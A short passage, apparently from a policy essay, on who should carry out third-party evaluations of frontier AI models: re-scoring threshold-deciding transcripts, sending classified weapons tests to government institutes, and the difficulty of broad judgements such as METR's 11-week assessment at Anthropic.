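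Re-scoring the runs that decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold would matter more, but graders would need the developer's transcripts, and getting them from most companies would require a law or a firm agreement. The work is manageable. If two people each spent an hour on each of 300 transcripts, they would need about 80 working days in total, and they could start with the attempts that decide the verdict. Long agent runs would take more time.

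Tests that involve classified knowledge of weapons should go to government institutes, which can hire people with clearance and have no clients to please. Broad judgements, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research, are the least suitable for a central body at this stage. METR's attempt to make such a judgement at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and its staff still disagreed about the evidence.
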